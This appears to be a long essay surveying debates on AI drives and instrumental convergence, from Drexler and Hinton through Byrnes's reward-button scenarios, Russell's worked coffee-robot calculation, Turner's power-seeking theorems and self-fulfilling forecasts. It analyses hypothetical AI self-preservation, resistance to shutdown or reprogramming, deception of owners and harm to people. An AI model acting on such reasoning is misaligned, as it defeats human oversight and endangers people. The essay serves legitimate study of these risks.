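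Unlike an animal, which has to act to live, a program can sit unused for a year and run as well as before, because people store it, copy it and start it. Drexler concludes that by default AI systems apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role, which he calls "responsive agency". He compares their development to the breeding of dogs and cattle, which lost some of their fitness for the wild because people selected them for usefulness.

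Drexler lists several ways in which AI systems come to pursue goals, including reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behavior according to a numerical reward, and training on human writing, which is full of people who want power and fear death. But he denies that these goals underlie everything else in the system, as survival does in an animal, so he thinks developers can change them through training and design. He also sees a danger in selecting systems to please people. Social media systems that operators selected to hold users' attention have harmed those users while working as intended.

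The philosopher Maarten Boudry relies on the same argument in *What Does AI Want?*, where he considers a moth whose wing markings deceive predators. The moth intends nothing, but the deception affects how many copies of its genes survive, so the genes have something like an interest in it. He says a deceptive language model has no such stake once it is in use, because its future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. That seems too strong as a general rule. Companies build on the models that customers like, so a model that flatters its users might be more likely to have successors. But people's choices drive this selection, as they do in dog breeding.

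The protection lasts only as long as people control the selection. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) centers on this distinction between breeding and going feral. It replies to the researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warn that AI able to evolve might be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. *The Selfish Machine*, which Boudry wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich, grants that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. Hawkins likewise told Fridman never to create a self-replicating system.

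Drexler argues that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only that some designs do not. This is a fair reply to anyone who holds that intelligence inevitably leads to ambition, but it is less help to someone who wants to know whether the next machine is safe. Developers might not choose a harmless design even if one exists, because they have obvious reasons to want machines that carry out long tasks by themselves.

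### Caring about one's own survival

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, goes further than Drexler and thinks that no machine of the present kind could care about its survival, however it was trained. He works in the enactive approach, which starts from living things and goes back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It must take in matter and energy to keep doing so, but if it opened itself completely, it would no longer be a separate thing. So it has to regulate what passes through the membrane according to its condition, and because it can fail, some things are good for it and others bad.

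In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Di Paolo said that to care about surviving, an AI would need a body that could fall apart, with parts that depend on one another and on the outside world. The body would not have to look human. He imagined a robot that loses skills it doesn't use but overheats when it uses them. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. A chatbot has nothing comparable at stake, because a wrong answer does not damage the network that produced it.

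Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals would realise it had to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. By contrast, on the enactive view, survival has to be the fundamental goal and cannot be a means to another goal.

Di Paolo and Hinton mean different things by wanting to survive. Di Paolo means that things matter to the system for its own sake, which is closer to felt desire than to anything an engineer could infer from a machine's behavior. Hinton's claim needs only functional desire. A machine that protected its power supply only until it had filled a reservoir would care about nothing in Di Paolo's sense, but it would still resist an operator who tried to unplug it early. Similarly, a water controller operates its gates even though its existence doesn't depend on the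 level it maintains. Di Paolo's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that today's systems have interests of their own, but much less reason to expect them to be passive.

### People who know and do not act

The arguments so far rely on analogy or on a definition of intelligence. Nobody has built Hawkins's machine, but neurologists have studied people who lost part of what connects knowledge to action.

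Dominique Laplane, Michel Baulac and colleagues described three such patients in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (1984). All three had recovered from toxic damage to the brain. Their intellect was normal and they had little or no trouble moving, but they did almost nothing on their own and became active only when someone prompted them. Scans showed damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select and start actions.

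In 1989, Laplane and colleagues reported on a larger series of eight patients with damage in the same region. These patients had also lost their drive but kept their intellect. Brain scans of seven of them showed low activity in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, compared with the rest of the brain, although the visible injury was mainly in the basal ganglia. *Auto-activation deficit* (2001), a later review by Laplane and Bruno Dubois whose title is now the usual name for the condition, describes a loss of spontaneous thought, feeling and behavior that outside stimulation can reverse.

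These patients are the best evidence that a person can understand the world and do very little about it, but the evidence is limited. The condition is rare, and the reports had no comparison group and described patients whom doctors noticed because they were inert. Some patients also developed elaborate compulsive routines, so the damage had not removed every source of unprompted action.

In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Liane Schmidt and colleagues identified more precisely what had failed by comparing 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease. In one task, the experimenters told each patient how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In the other, a harder squeeze won a larger share of a varying sum of money. The two groups followed the instructions equally well. Their skin reacted similarly to the sums on offer, a sign that both registered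 what was at stake. The Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for larger sums, but those with auto-activation deficit did not.

This fits Hawkins's argument only partly. His machine would have a neocortex but no older brain to rate its plans, whereas these patients still reacted to the money, so something in them was rating it. That rating did not affect what their hands did. In decision-theory terms, they seem to have had a world model and at least part of an objective, but to have lost the choice rule that connects these to action. The study therefore supports the claim that knowledge alone does not produce action, but it does not show that what was missing is a desire. A spoken instruction was enough to replace the missing element.

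### People who know better and choose worse

Antoine Bechara, Hanna Damasio and colleagues studied a different failure in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997). They gave the Iowa gambling task to ten healthy people and six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that helps connect choices with emotion. Each player drew 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card paid some play money, and some also carried a penalty.

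| Decks | Paid per card | Penalties over ten cards | Result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

The experimenters stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask the players what they thought was going on. Seven of the healthy players eventually explained which decks were better and why. The other three never did, but chose well anyway. Three of the six patients also worked out which decks were better, but kept choosing the worse ones. Healthy players began to sweat slightly when they were about to choose from a bad deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such response. The researchers concluded that bodily signals learned from past results help people choose well, and that knowledge without those signals may not be enough.

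Later work has weakened that conclusion. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) gave the task to 20 healthy people and asked them much more detailed questions. Players who chose well nearly always had conscious knowledge that could explain their choices, so there was little sign that bodily reactions guided them before conscious knowledge did. In the original game, the bad decks pay more at the start and the penalties come later, so players first learn to prefer them and then have to switch. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) reordered the cards to remove that early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients' difficulty may therefore be in giving up a learned preference.

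All that remains of the original finding is three people who could say which decks were better but did not act on that knowledge. This is a very small sample, although both Humeans and anti-Humeans would expect such people to exist. For machines, it matters more that these patients kept playing. They had lost the signal that should have warned them off, and they continued to act on an old preference that their knowledge failed to correct. An engineer who removed something like fear from a learning machine but left its other preferences in place would have no reason to expect it to be passive.

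### What to put in place of the old brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts most of Hawkins's account of the brain and agrees that goals are separate from intelligence, but he thinks the difficulty starts there. Hawkins wants intelligent machines to build settlements on Mars rather than sit idle, so someone must give them a motive. In a review of Hawkins's book, which he opened to discussion on Numenta's forum as *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, Byrnes asked what that person should write to create the motive.

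Byrnes calls the missing component the Judge. It does the job of the older brain in the tiger example, approving some of the learner's ideas and rejecting others. If the Judge were itself an intelligent system that understood the world, it would need a motive too, and the same problem would arise again. Byrnes therefore assumes that the Judge is fairly simple code. But a robot building a Mars colony may need a lubricant for a gear in an oxygen machine, and simple code can't identify a lubricant. His solution is for approval to spread backwards. The Judge starts by approving of the colony. When the learner imagines an oxygen machine leading to a colony, the Judge marks the machine as good, then the gear, and then the lubricant, without understanding any of them. Value spread backwards in a similar way in Samuel's program, from pieces to mobility.

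Byrnes sees two ways for this to go wrong. First, the Judge's code may not capture what its author wants. A company might tell a machine running the business that a higher share price is good and a lower one bad. The machine might make good decisions for a year or two, then learn enough to hack the stock exchange. Second, the marks the Judge has already given may come to differ from those it would give if it saw the results. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose book encourages readers to use the neocortex to thwart the old brain. If evolution's Judge cannot keep control of Hawkins, Byrnes thinks, Hawkins should be less confident that an engineer's Judge will keep control of a machine.

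On the forum, Byrnes asked readers to imagine a new job at the FBI, which has a supercomputer that devotes 90 percent of its power to a brain-like learner and 10 percent to a motivational system. He asked what code the motivational system should run to make the machine follow proper orders in letter and spirit. One reader suggested rewarding it for the number of rogue AIs it caught, but admitted that this had the same kind of flaw as the share price. That reader preferred a mixture of many rough measures, as in animals, because a mixture is harder to cheat. Another suggested that the owner could reward and punish the robot.

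Byrnes took the second idea seriously and imagined a remote control with buttons for "good" and "bad". The robot might come to like having its owner's approval, having the owner press the "good" button, or having that button pressed by anyone. In the first case, it might deceive the owner when it expected not to be caught. In the second, it might force the owner to keep pressing the button, and in the third, it might kill the owner and press the button itself. All three robots would behave alike during training, as long as the owner pressed the button only when satisfied and the robot could not interfere. Byrnes did not know how to tell which one an engineer would get.

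These scenarios are speculative, and Byrnes does not claim that they will happen. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody knows how to write the Judge. This is a good answer to Hawkins, who treats the safeguards as ordinary engineering. Automatic braking works because a car's designers know what a collision is and can build a sensor for it, but nobody has a sensor for what the owner would approve of if he understood.

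One reader proposed doing without a Judge. The reader thought Hawkins had in mind a slice of artificial cortex that only answers questions, such as whether it will rain next month. On this view, a person fills the role of the basal ganglia by asking the question, so the machine needs no drive. Another reader doubted that this removed the drive altogether, because answering is also an action, and something must make the machine answer instead of producing no output or a different one.

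The patients with auto-activation deficit make the first reader's idea plausible, but requests moved them only because they still understood requests and were disposed to comply. Designers would have to build or train that disposition into a machine. It could be a minimal functional desire that lasts only as long as the task, and it would still turn knowledge into action. The request would also set the action's goal. If someone asked such a machine to fill the reservoir and it controlled the sluice, it could flood the village without any drive of its own.

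A learner without drives might also be limited in how much it could learn. Byrnes once favoured building systems that only learn to predict, but lost enthusiasm partly because he came to think they would not be capable enough. Hard problems require a thinker to break them into parts, try an approach and abandon it when it fails, and he tentatively believes people learn to do this because some thoughts prove more rewarding than others. Hawkins's own theory raises a similar doubt. He told Fridman that we learn a new house by walking through it and opening the doors, and that the brain builds its models through movement. A machine that learned this way would have to choose which door to open next, so it would need some way to rank its options before its model of the house was complete.

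## The robot that fetches coffee

In September 2019, LeCun posted online an article in which he and Zador argued that intelligence brings no urge to dominate. Other AI researchers argued with both men in the comments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied by describing a robot that has no such urge and whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. Russell claimed that the robot would press the button.

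His reply drew on a theory of instrumental goals that researchers had been developing for more than ten years.

### Goals that serve other goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still be harmful. He expected any sufficiently advanced system to improve itself, guard its goals against modification, protect itself from damage, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

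*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot whose objective is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, because its objective gives no negative weight to murder. It could also use money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to rob banks. It would resist an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

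Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, would help with many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests that the machine feels an urge, as a person feels hunger. Most people file their tax returns, and doing so helps them with many of their goals, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. A machine could likewise protect itself without valuing its own survival.

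Bostrom added that an aim that usually helps may take more effort or resources than it is worth to a particular agent. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. Likewise, an agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may do better to leave them alone. Whether Russell's robot presses the button also depends on what it would gain and lose by doing so, and his example is simple enough to calculate both.

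### The coffee calculation

Russell set his example in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices made in steps. It has five parts:

- The states are the situations that can occur, such as "two steps from the coffee, with the person watching" or "switched off".
- The actions are what the robot can do in each state, here taking a step or disabling the person.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that they depend on nothing earlier.
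- The reward is a number attached to what happens, here 1 when the robot delivers the coffee and 0 otherwise.
- The discount factor, written γ, reduces the value of later rewards. A reward that arrives after *t* steps counts for γ*ᵗ* times its size.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward from any state. The robot's world model is the transition probabilities, its objective is the reward, and its choice rule is to take the action with the highest expected total.

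Russell gave no numbers, so suppose that the coffee takes three steps, that the robot has learned that the person switches it off with a probability of 5 percent at each step, and that γ is 0.99. Each step then multiplies the value of the coffee by 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so ignoring the person from the start is worth 0.9405³, or 0.832. If the robot can instead disable the person first, in one step and without risk, the coffee is certain but arrives after four steps, so this plan is worth 0.99⁴, or 0.961. Waiting before disabling the person would lower the value, because the robot could be switched off in the meantime.

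| Plan | Chance that the coffee arrives | Steps if it arrives | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the person | 0.857 | 3 | 0.832 |
| Disable the person after two steps | 0.903 | 4 | 0.867 |
| Disable the person after one step | 0.950 | 4 | 0.913 |
| Disable the person at once | 1 | 4 | 0.961 |

The optimal policy therefore disables the person at once. The robot gets no reward for doing this or for staying switched on. Both matter only because they make the coffee more likely, and disabling the person is worth 0.129 of a cup more than ignoring them.

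Russell stressed that his robot has no hatred, built-in emotions or survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully". That desire is functional, consisting of a reward and a rule for choosing between plans. An engineer could add something like fear by giving the robot a separate penalty for being off. This would widen the gap between the plans, but the robot disables the person even without it. LeCun pointed out that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, and that its owner can then turn it off. He was right, because staying on brings no reward after the delivery in this model, whereas a survival instinct would persist, but the robot has already disabled the person by the time it delivers the coffee.

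With these numbers, the robot disables the person only if the risk of being switched off is above about 0.33 percent a step. Disabling the person delays the coffee by one step, which lowers its value by about 1 percent. The plans are equally good when (1 − *p*)³ = 0.99, where *p* is the risk at each step. Russell also said that the robot would press the button if the chance of switch-off was above zero, "however small". That is true only if disabling the person takes no time and loses the robot no reward. His robot only has to press a button, and he mentioned no delay or loss of reward.

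A machine also has more reason to deal with small threats of interruption when its task is long. If the coffee were 100 steps away, a risk of about 0.01 percent a step would be enough to make disabling the person worthwhile, because the robot would face the risk many more times but disabling the person would still delay it by only one step.

### Safeguards in the objective

LeCun answered that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He compared this to building cars without brakes. In the coffee example, a safeguard term could be small, since any penalty above 0.129 for disabling the person makes ignoring them the robot's best plan.

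LeCun also argued that instrumental goals influence behavior much less than built-in objectives do, again citing orangutans. The coffee robot's incentive to disable the person is indeed weak, worth only about an eighth of a cup of coffee. But a weak incentive is enough when nothing outweighs it, and in Russell's example the robot's objective gives no weight to the person.

Deciding what a safeguard term should cover is difficult. Suppose the robot could also lock the person out of the room, which takes one step and carries no risk. A penalty for disabling people does not apply to locking doors, so this plan is still worth 0.961 and the robot locks the door. Designers could instead penalise anything that makes switch-off less likely. They would then have to define a baseline for that likelihood, because walking faster also gives the person less time to reach the switch.

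Zador raised a similar possibility as an objection to Russell, saying that an all-powerful robot would have endless ways to survive without killing anyone, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Another participant, Richard Mallah, argued that an objective would need more caveats than anyone could list, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before getting it right.

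Russell's remedy was to stop giving machines fixed objectives, because he saw no hope of working out the right one beforehand and installing it. He proposed that machines should be uncertain about what people want and should avoid disturbing parts of the world whose value is unclear to them. Such a coffee robot would not conclude that nobody minds just because locking people out carries no penalty. Both this approach and a safeguard term would change the objective in his example, so on this point he and LeCun were closer than their tone suggested. They disagreed about how hard it would be to get the objective right.

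### Objectives that people can revise

LeCun did not think that designers had to foresee everything. He said they would be incompetent if they had no way to add new terms to the objective when something went wrong, and that people already correct one another's objectives through education and law. As an example, he said that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

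Russell thought this proved his own point. He said Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and was fortunate to be able to reset it. Nobody had managed to reset the fossil-fuel companies, which in his view were maximising a fixed objective, had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and had outwitted the rest of humanity. LeCun conceded that society's methods for correcting corporations and governments occasionally fail, and he considered this a more immediate threat than AI.

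Facebook's system could not stop its engineers from changing it, but the coffee robot can use its button to stop the person. Suppose the person never switches the robot off but might reprogram it to fetch tea. Tea earns nothing under the robot's present objective, so a 5 percent chance of reprogramming lowers the value of the trip as much as a 5 percent chance of switch-off did. The robot therefore disables the person for the same gain of 0.129 of a cup. LeCun's mechanism works if the machine cannot interfere with it or has an objective that gives it no reason to.

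*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the idea that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to take the means to any of its goals. This may be correct about what rationality requires, but it gives little protection against the coffee robot, which compares its possible futures in advance and scores them all by its current objective.

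### Zador's claim that such solutions are rare

Zador guessed that attacking people would almost never be the best plan in a realistic situation, as opposed to an example built to make it so. People would retaliate, or they might build other robots to protect themselves. He compared the killer robot's plan to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is a correct but unnatural answer. He thought people think of killing first because humans so often resort to it.

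The threat of retaliation can change the robot's choice. If the person would switch the robot off for good after a failed attempt to disable them, the attempt is worth 0.961 times its chance of success. Ignoring the person is then better once the chance of failure exceeds about 13 percent. People who can defend themselves are therefore safer from the robot, but this protection weakens as machines become more capable.

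Russell answered that he had only described one decision process and stated its optimal solution, and that changing the process would not make that solution wrong. This is a fair defence of the example, but it doesn't show how often real machines would face such a choice. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested in the same discussion that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem of wrong objectives, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

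### The power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, was trying to prove a general result about instrumental goals when the argument began. He later complained that none of the participants had stated the question precisely. He thought they should have specified an environment and a set of beliefs about the machine's objective, then debated how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal.

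Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they took the best value the agent could obtain from it under each possible reward function *R*, and averaged these values:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\**ᵣ*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\**ᵣ* is the value of an optimal policy for the reward function, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can never leave its present state has a power of 1/2, the average of such a number. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because it can pick the better one.

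They then proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, an action that leads to more options than another tends to be optimal. "Tends" here means that if you take any reward function and shuffle which states receive which rewards, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer.

Suppose a robot can end up in the kitchen, in the office, or switched off, and these outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, one of the rooms has the highest reward, so it is optimal to avoid being switched off. With more rooms, the proportion would be higher. Turner and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in a single final state, whereas surviving leaves thousands of possible patterns of play. Most reward functions therefore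 favour not dying immediately, even though few resemble the game's real score.

Zador had guessed that killing people would almost never be the best plan. Turner and colleagues showed that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions in many environments, so it is hard to dismiss the tendency as peculiar to Russell's example. But they did not address Zador's claim. Their theorem on shutdown does not specify how an agent would avoid it, and locking a door would work as well as attacking someone. They only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power would leave others with less of it.

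The proofs also depend on strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in and follows an exactly optimal policy. The result about shutdown applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so a few steps of delay don't lower that average. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation. They expected their main conclusions to hold anyway.

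### Counting objectives

Counting every shuffle of the values equally is the most questionable step in applying these theorems to real machines. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values gives us someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't show that he could easily have turned out that way. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most shuffles would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Similarly, designers do not choose a robot's objective by shuffling numbers.

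Thorstad also suggests replacing the single state of being shut down with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. A machine that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move around inside and do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept this, engineers have an easy way to make machines retire. But one could reply that a sensible machine would value all of those states about as much as being off. Thorstad finds that reply plausible, but it means that we can't predict much about what the machine will do from the number of states. This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, but it doesn't apply to Russell's calculation, which uses one stated reward function.

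Turner himself later had doubts about the theorems. A critic had told him that studying optimal policies was misguided. The critic argued that the best arrangement of human neurons for reproduction would probably have us born knowing vast amounts, which tells us nothing about how people behave. Turner disagreed at first, but later called his failure to listen a serious error. He still thought the theorems were interesting as results about the goals a system uses internally when it plans. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where "x-risk" means existential risk, he argued that rewards in modern machine learning are tools for adjusting a system's parameters and do not create a system that explicitly seeks them. In 2019, LeCun had made the related point that trained systems carry out their tasks without consulting the objective. Russell's robot differs from such systems because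 it is, by definition, optimal for its reward.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test how far the convergence thesis holds. He imagined a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asked whether it would be more likely to choose some kinds of action than others. He counted an agent with *N* options as biased towards one of them if its probability of choosing that option was greater than 1/*N*. He found that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom had predicted, towards preserving its present desires.

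Whether a random agent would tend to keep its options open was less clear. An action that allows more choices later is part of more plans, so the agent is somewhat more likely to choose it. But the action also leaves more to chance, which makes the agent somewhat less likely to choose it. Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. He concluded that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence is likely to end in catastrophe.

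The way Gallow chooses desires at random affects this result. He assumes that how much the agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes another. But a robot that values a cup of coffee at nine o'clock would presumably value one at a minute past nine almost as much, and an action that helped with the first would often help with the second. An agent whose desires are related in this way might be more biased than Gallow found, though the direction of the bias would depend on the desires. His conclusion is also about what we can predict without knowing the machine's goal, and we know the coffee robot's goal.

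Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad, finding some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He represents the agent's choices as a tree that branches at each decision or chance event, and assigns random values to the final outcomes without favouring any of them. But no measure of power can rank every pair of options. If a robot could control either the kitchen or the garage, for instance, we would need to know what it was for to predict which it would choose. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Russell's robot has that kind of power in its very small world, because pressing one button removes the only thing that could stop it from fetching the coffee.

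### People who fetch coffee

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the picture of intelligence behind these arguments. In response to Hinton's argument that an intelligent agent would seek to survive, she told Quanta Magazine that a person asked to get a cup of coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. She said humans do not operate this way, even though people find it obvious that a rational agent would.

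Mitchell is right about people, and the main reason seems to be that they care about more than coffee. Thorstad makes the same point about money. It would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the coffee calculation, such a person's penalty for disabling someone is far above 0.129. The calculation would therefore lead us to expect what Mitchell observes in people, but her observation does not show what a machine without those other concerns would do.

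People also tend to settle for a plan that is good enough, while Russell's robot always takes the best one. If a robot took the first plan it found worth at least 0.8, and the first plan it considered was simply walking to the coffee, it would leave the person alone, because that plan is worth 0.832. Its objective would still give the person no value. But this protection is fragile. If the risk of switch-off rose to 10 percent a step, walking would be worth only 0.707, and the robot would go on to consider other plans.

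Mitchell's example also involves a much larger ambition than that of Russell's robot, which disables one person and has no use for the world's resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that an agent might not be interested in controlling everything if its objective is easy to satisfy or concerns only the near future. Bostrom thought that even a limited goal could lead to unlimited demands for resources. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32. But he added that this would happen only if the checking had no relevant cost, so a small charge for electricity might be enough to stop it.

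Mitchell thinks the single-minded maximiser in these arguments is modelled on the large corporation, an idea she takes from the writer Ted Chiang. Russell had used corporations as his example of the harm done by pursuing a fixed objective. Mitchell and Russell agree that such maximisers exist and can be destructive, but Mitchell doubts that intelligence in general works this way.

Russell's example requires a machine that chooses the plan that scores highest on its objective, and an objective that includes the coffee but not the person. It does not require intelligence in general to work this way. Even if the machine felt nothing, it would act on the harmful conclusion that disabling someone makes the coffee more likely. If its designers deducted more than 0.129 from the score of any plan that interfered with the person, the machine would still conclude that disabling them makes the coffee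 more likely, but it would leave them alone, and would not need feelings to do so.

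## Forecasters that change what they forecast

Russell's robot disabled a person because its designers had given it the task of delivering coffee. A machine that only predicts has no such task. Suppose a newspaper owns a program, trained on old bank records, that prints the chance of a run on a certain bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. The program controls only the number it prints, and nobody has given it a preferred outcome. But depositors who read a high number in the newspaper could panic and start a run. Whether the program would come to print high numbers because they cause runs depends on how people train and select it.

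### Learning from a fixed record

An engineer trains a forecaster on past data by giving it the facts known before some event, having it output a probability for that event, and adjusting it according to what happened. A common penalty is the logarithmic loss, which for a forecast of probability *p* is −ln *p* if the event happened and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. A forecast of 0.9 therefore has a loss of 0.105 if the event happened and 2.303 if it didn't. This rule is "proper", meaning that a forecaster with no influence over the event gets its lowest expected loss by reporting the probability it actually assigns to the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that developers train large language models with the same loss.

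Forecasts made during training cannot change the record. A forecast about a bank that failed in 1931 cannot frighten its depositors or affect whether it failed, so the program can lower its loss only by forecasting better. In the coffee calculation, disabling the person raised the robot's expected reward, but here no form of influence lowers the loss, so training does not strengthen a tendency to use it.

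*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that prediction should be the easiest objective to get a trained system to adopt faithfully because it is so simple. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope adds that such systems predict without having a desire to predict, much as people see without making it a goal to see well in the long run. Both arguments concern what training rewards, but a system can also pick up habits that training never tested. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a model trained only on historical data might start to influence outcomes once it is in use and has learned that it can.

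### A forecast that causes a bank run

Once people act on forecasts, the record of outcomes is no longer fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that judges a borrower to be risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. A forecast can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that if an app names the fastest route, enough drivers may follow it to cause a traffic jam.

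Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. In a simplified version, suppose that depositors stay calm if the newspaper puts the chance below one half, and that a run then has a probability of 0.2. If the forecast is one half or more, many depositors panic and the probability rises to 0.98. Only two forecasts confirm themselves, 0.2 and 0.98. The expected loss of a forecast that confirms itself is

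loss(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

| Forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Loss if there is a run | Loss if there is none | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 3.912 | 0.098 |

Both forecasts match the true probability once people have read them, but the second has less than a fifth of the expected loss of the first. If developers try many programs and keep the one with the lowest loss on the outcomes that follow, they will keep one that predicts the run.

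A nearly certain bank run is easier to forecast than a merely possible one, so its expected loss is lower. This advantage comes from the certainty, not from the run itself. If the two self-confirming forecasts were 0.02 and 0.8, the expected losses would be 0.098 and 0.500, and the same selection would produce a newspaper that calms its readers.

A program could also make this choice by calculation. Its world model would include that printing 0.98 causes a run on the bank, its objective would be a low loss, and its choice rule would pick the forecast with the lowest expected loss. It would then cause the run as a means to a low loss, without disliking the bank.

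In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the characters discuss a machine that answers questions with very accurate forecasts, and wonder whether it would learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Demski compares the danger to that of an assassination market, where a person can profit by betting that someone will die and then killing them. An engineer in the story objects that the machine doesn't distinguish its answer from the event it predicts, so it cannot account for how one affects the other.

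The engineer's objection may hold for a particular program, but selection can favour programs that cause runs even if none of them considers its own effects. A program may also be able to consider its effects without understanding itself in detail. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that a rough belief about forecasters in general might be enough, such as that a superb predictor's forecasts tend to come true.

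### What different training methods reward

Suppose a run happened in one out of five cases before the newspaper published any forecasts. A program trained on those cases learns to print 0.2. The depositors stay calm and the forecast remains accurate. Nothing in the program's training favors 0.98, because the training never included the effects of printing it.

Suppose the newspaper retrains the program each year on the latest results. Perdomo and colleagues studied this procedure, in which each new model minimises the loss on data that the previous model helped to produce. If the first model printed 0.2, retraining would leave the forecast there. If a faulty first model printed 0.6, depositors would panic, and retraining on the resulting runs would produce a model that prints 0.98, as would later models. Retraining can therefore perpetuate the runs because of the first forecast, not because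 runs give a lower loss.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it induces would leave it unchanged. Their "performatively optimal" model is the one with the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it would itself cause. The optimal model's forecast need not match the probability that results from it, which they show with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. In one numerical case, the chance of heads is 0.6 plus 0.3 times the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half, and the loss is the squared error.

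| Forecaster | Forecast | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.234 |
| Stable under retraining | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.230 |
| Optimal given its influence | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.225 |

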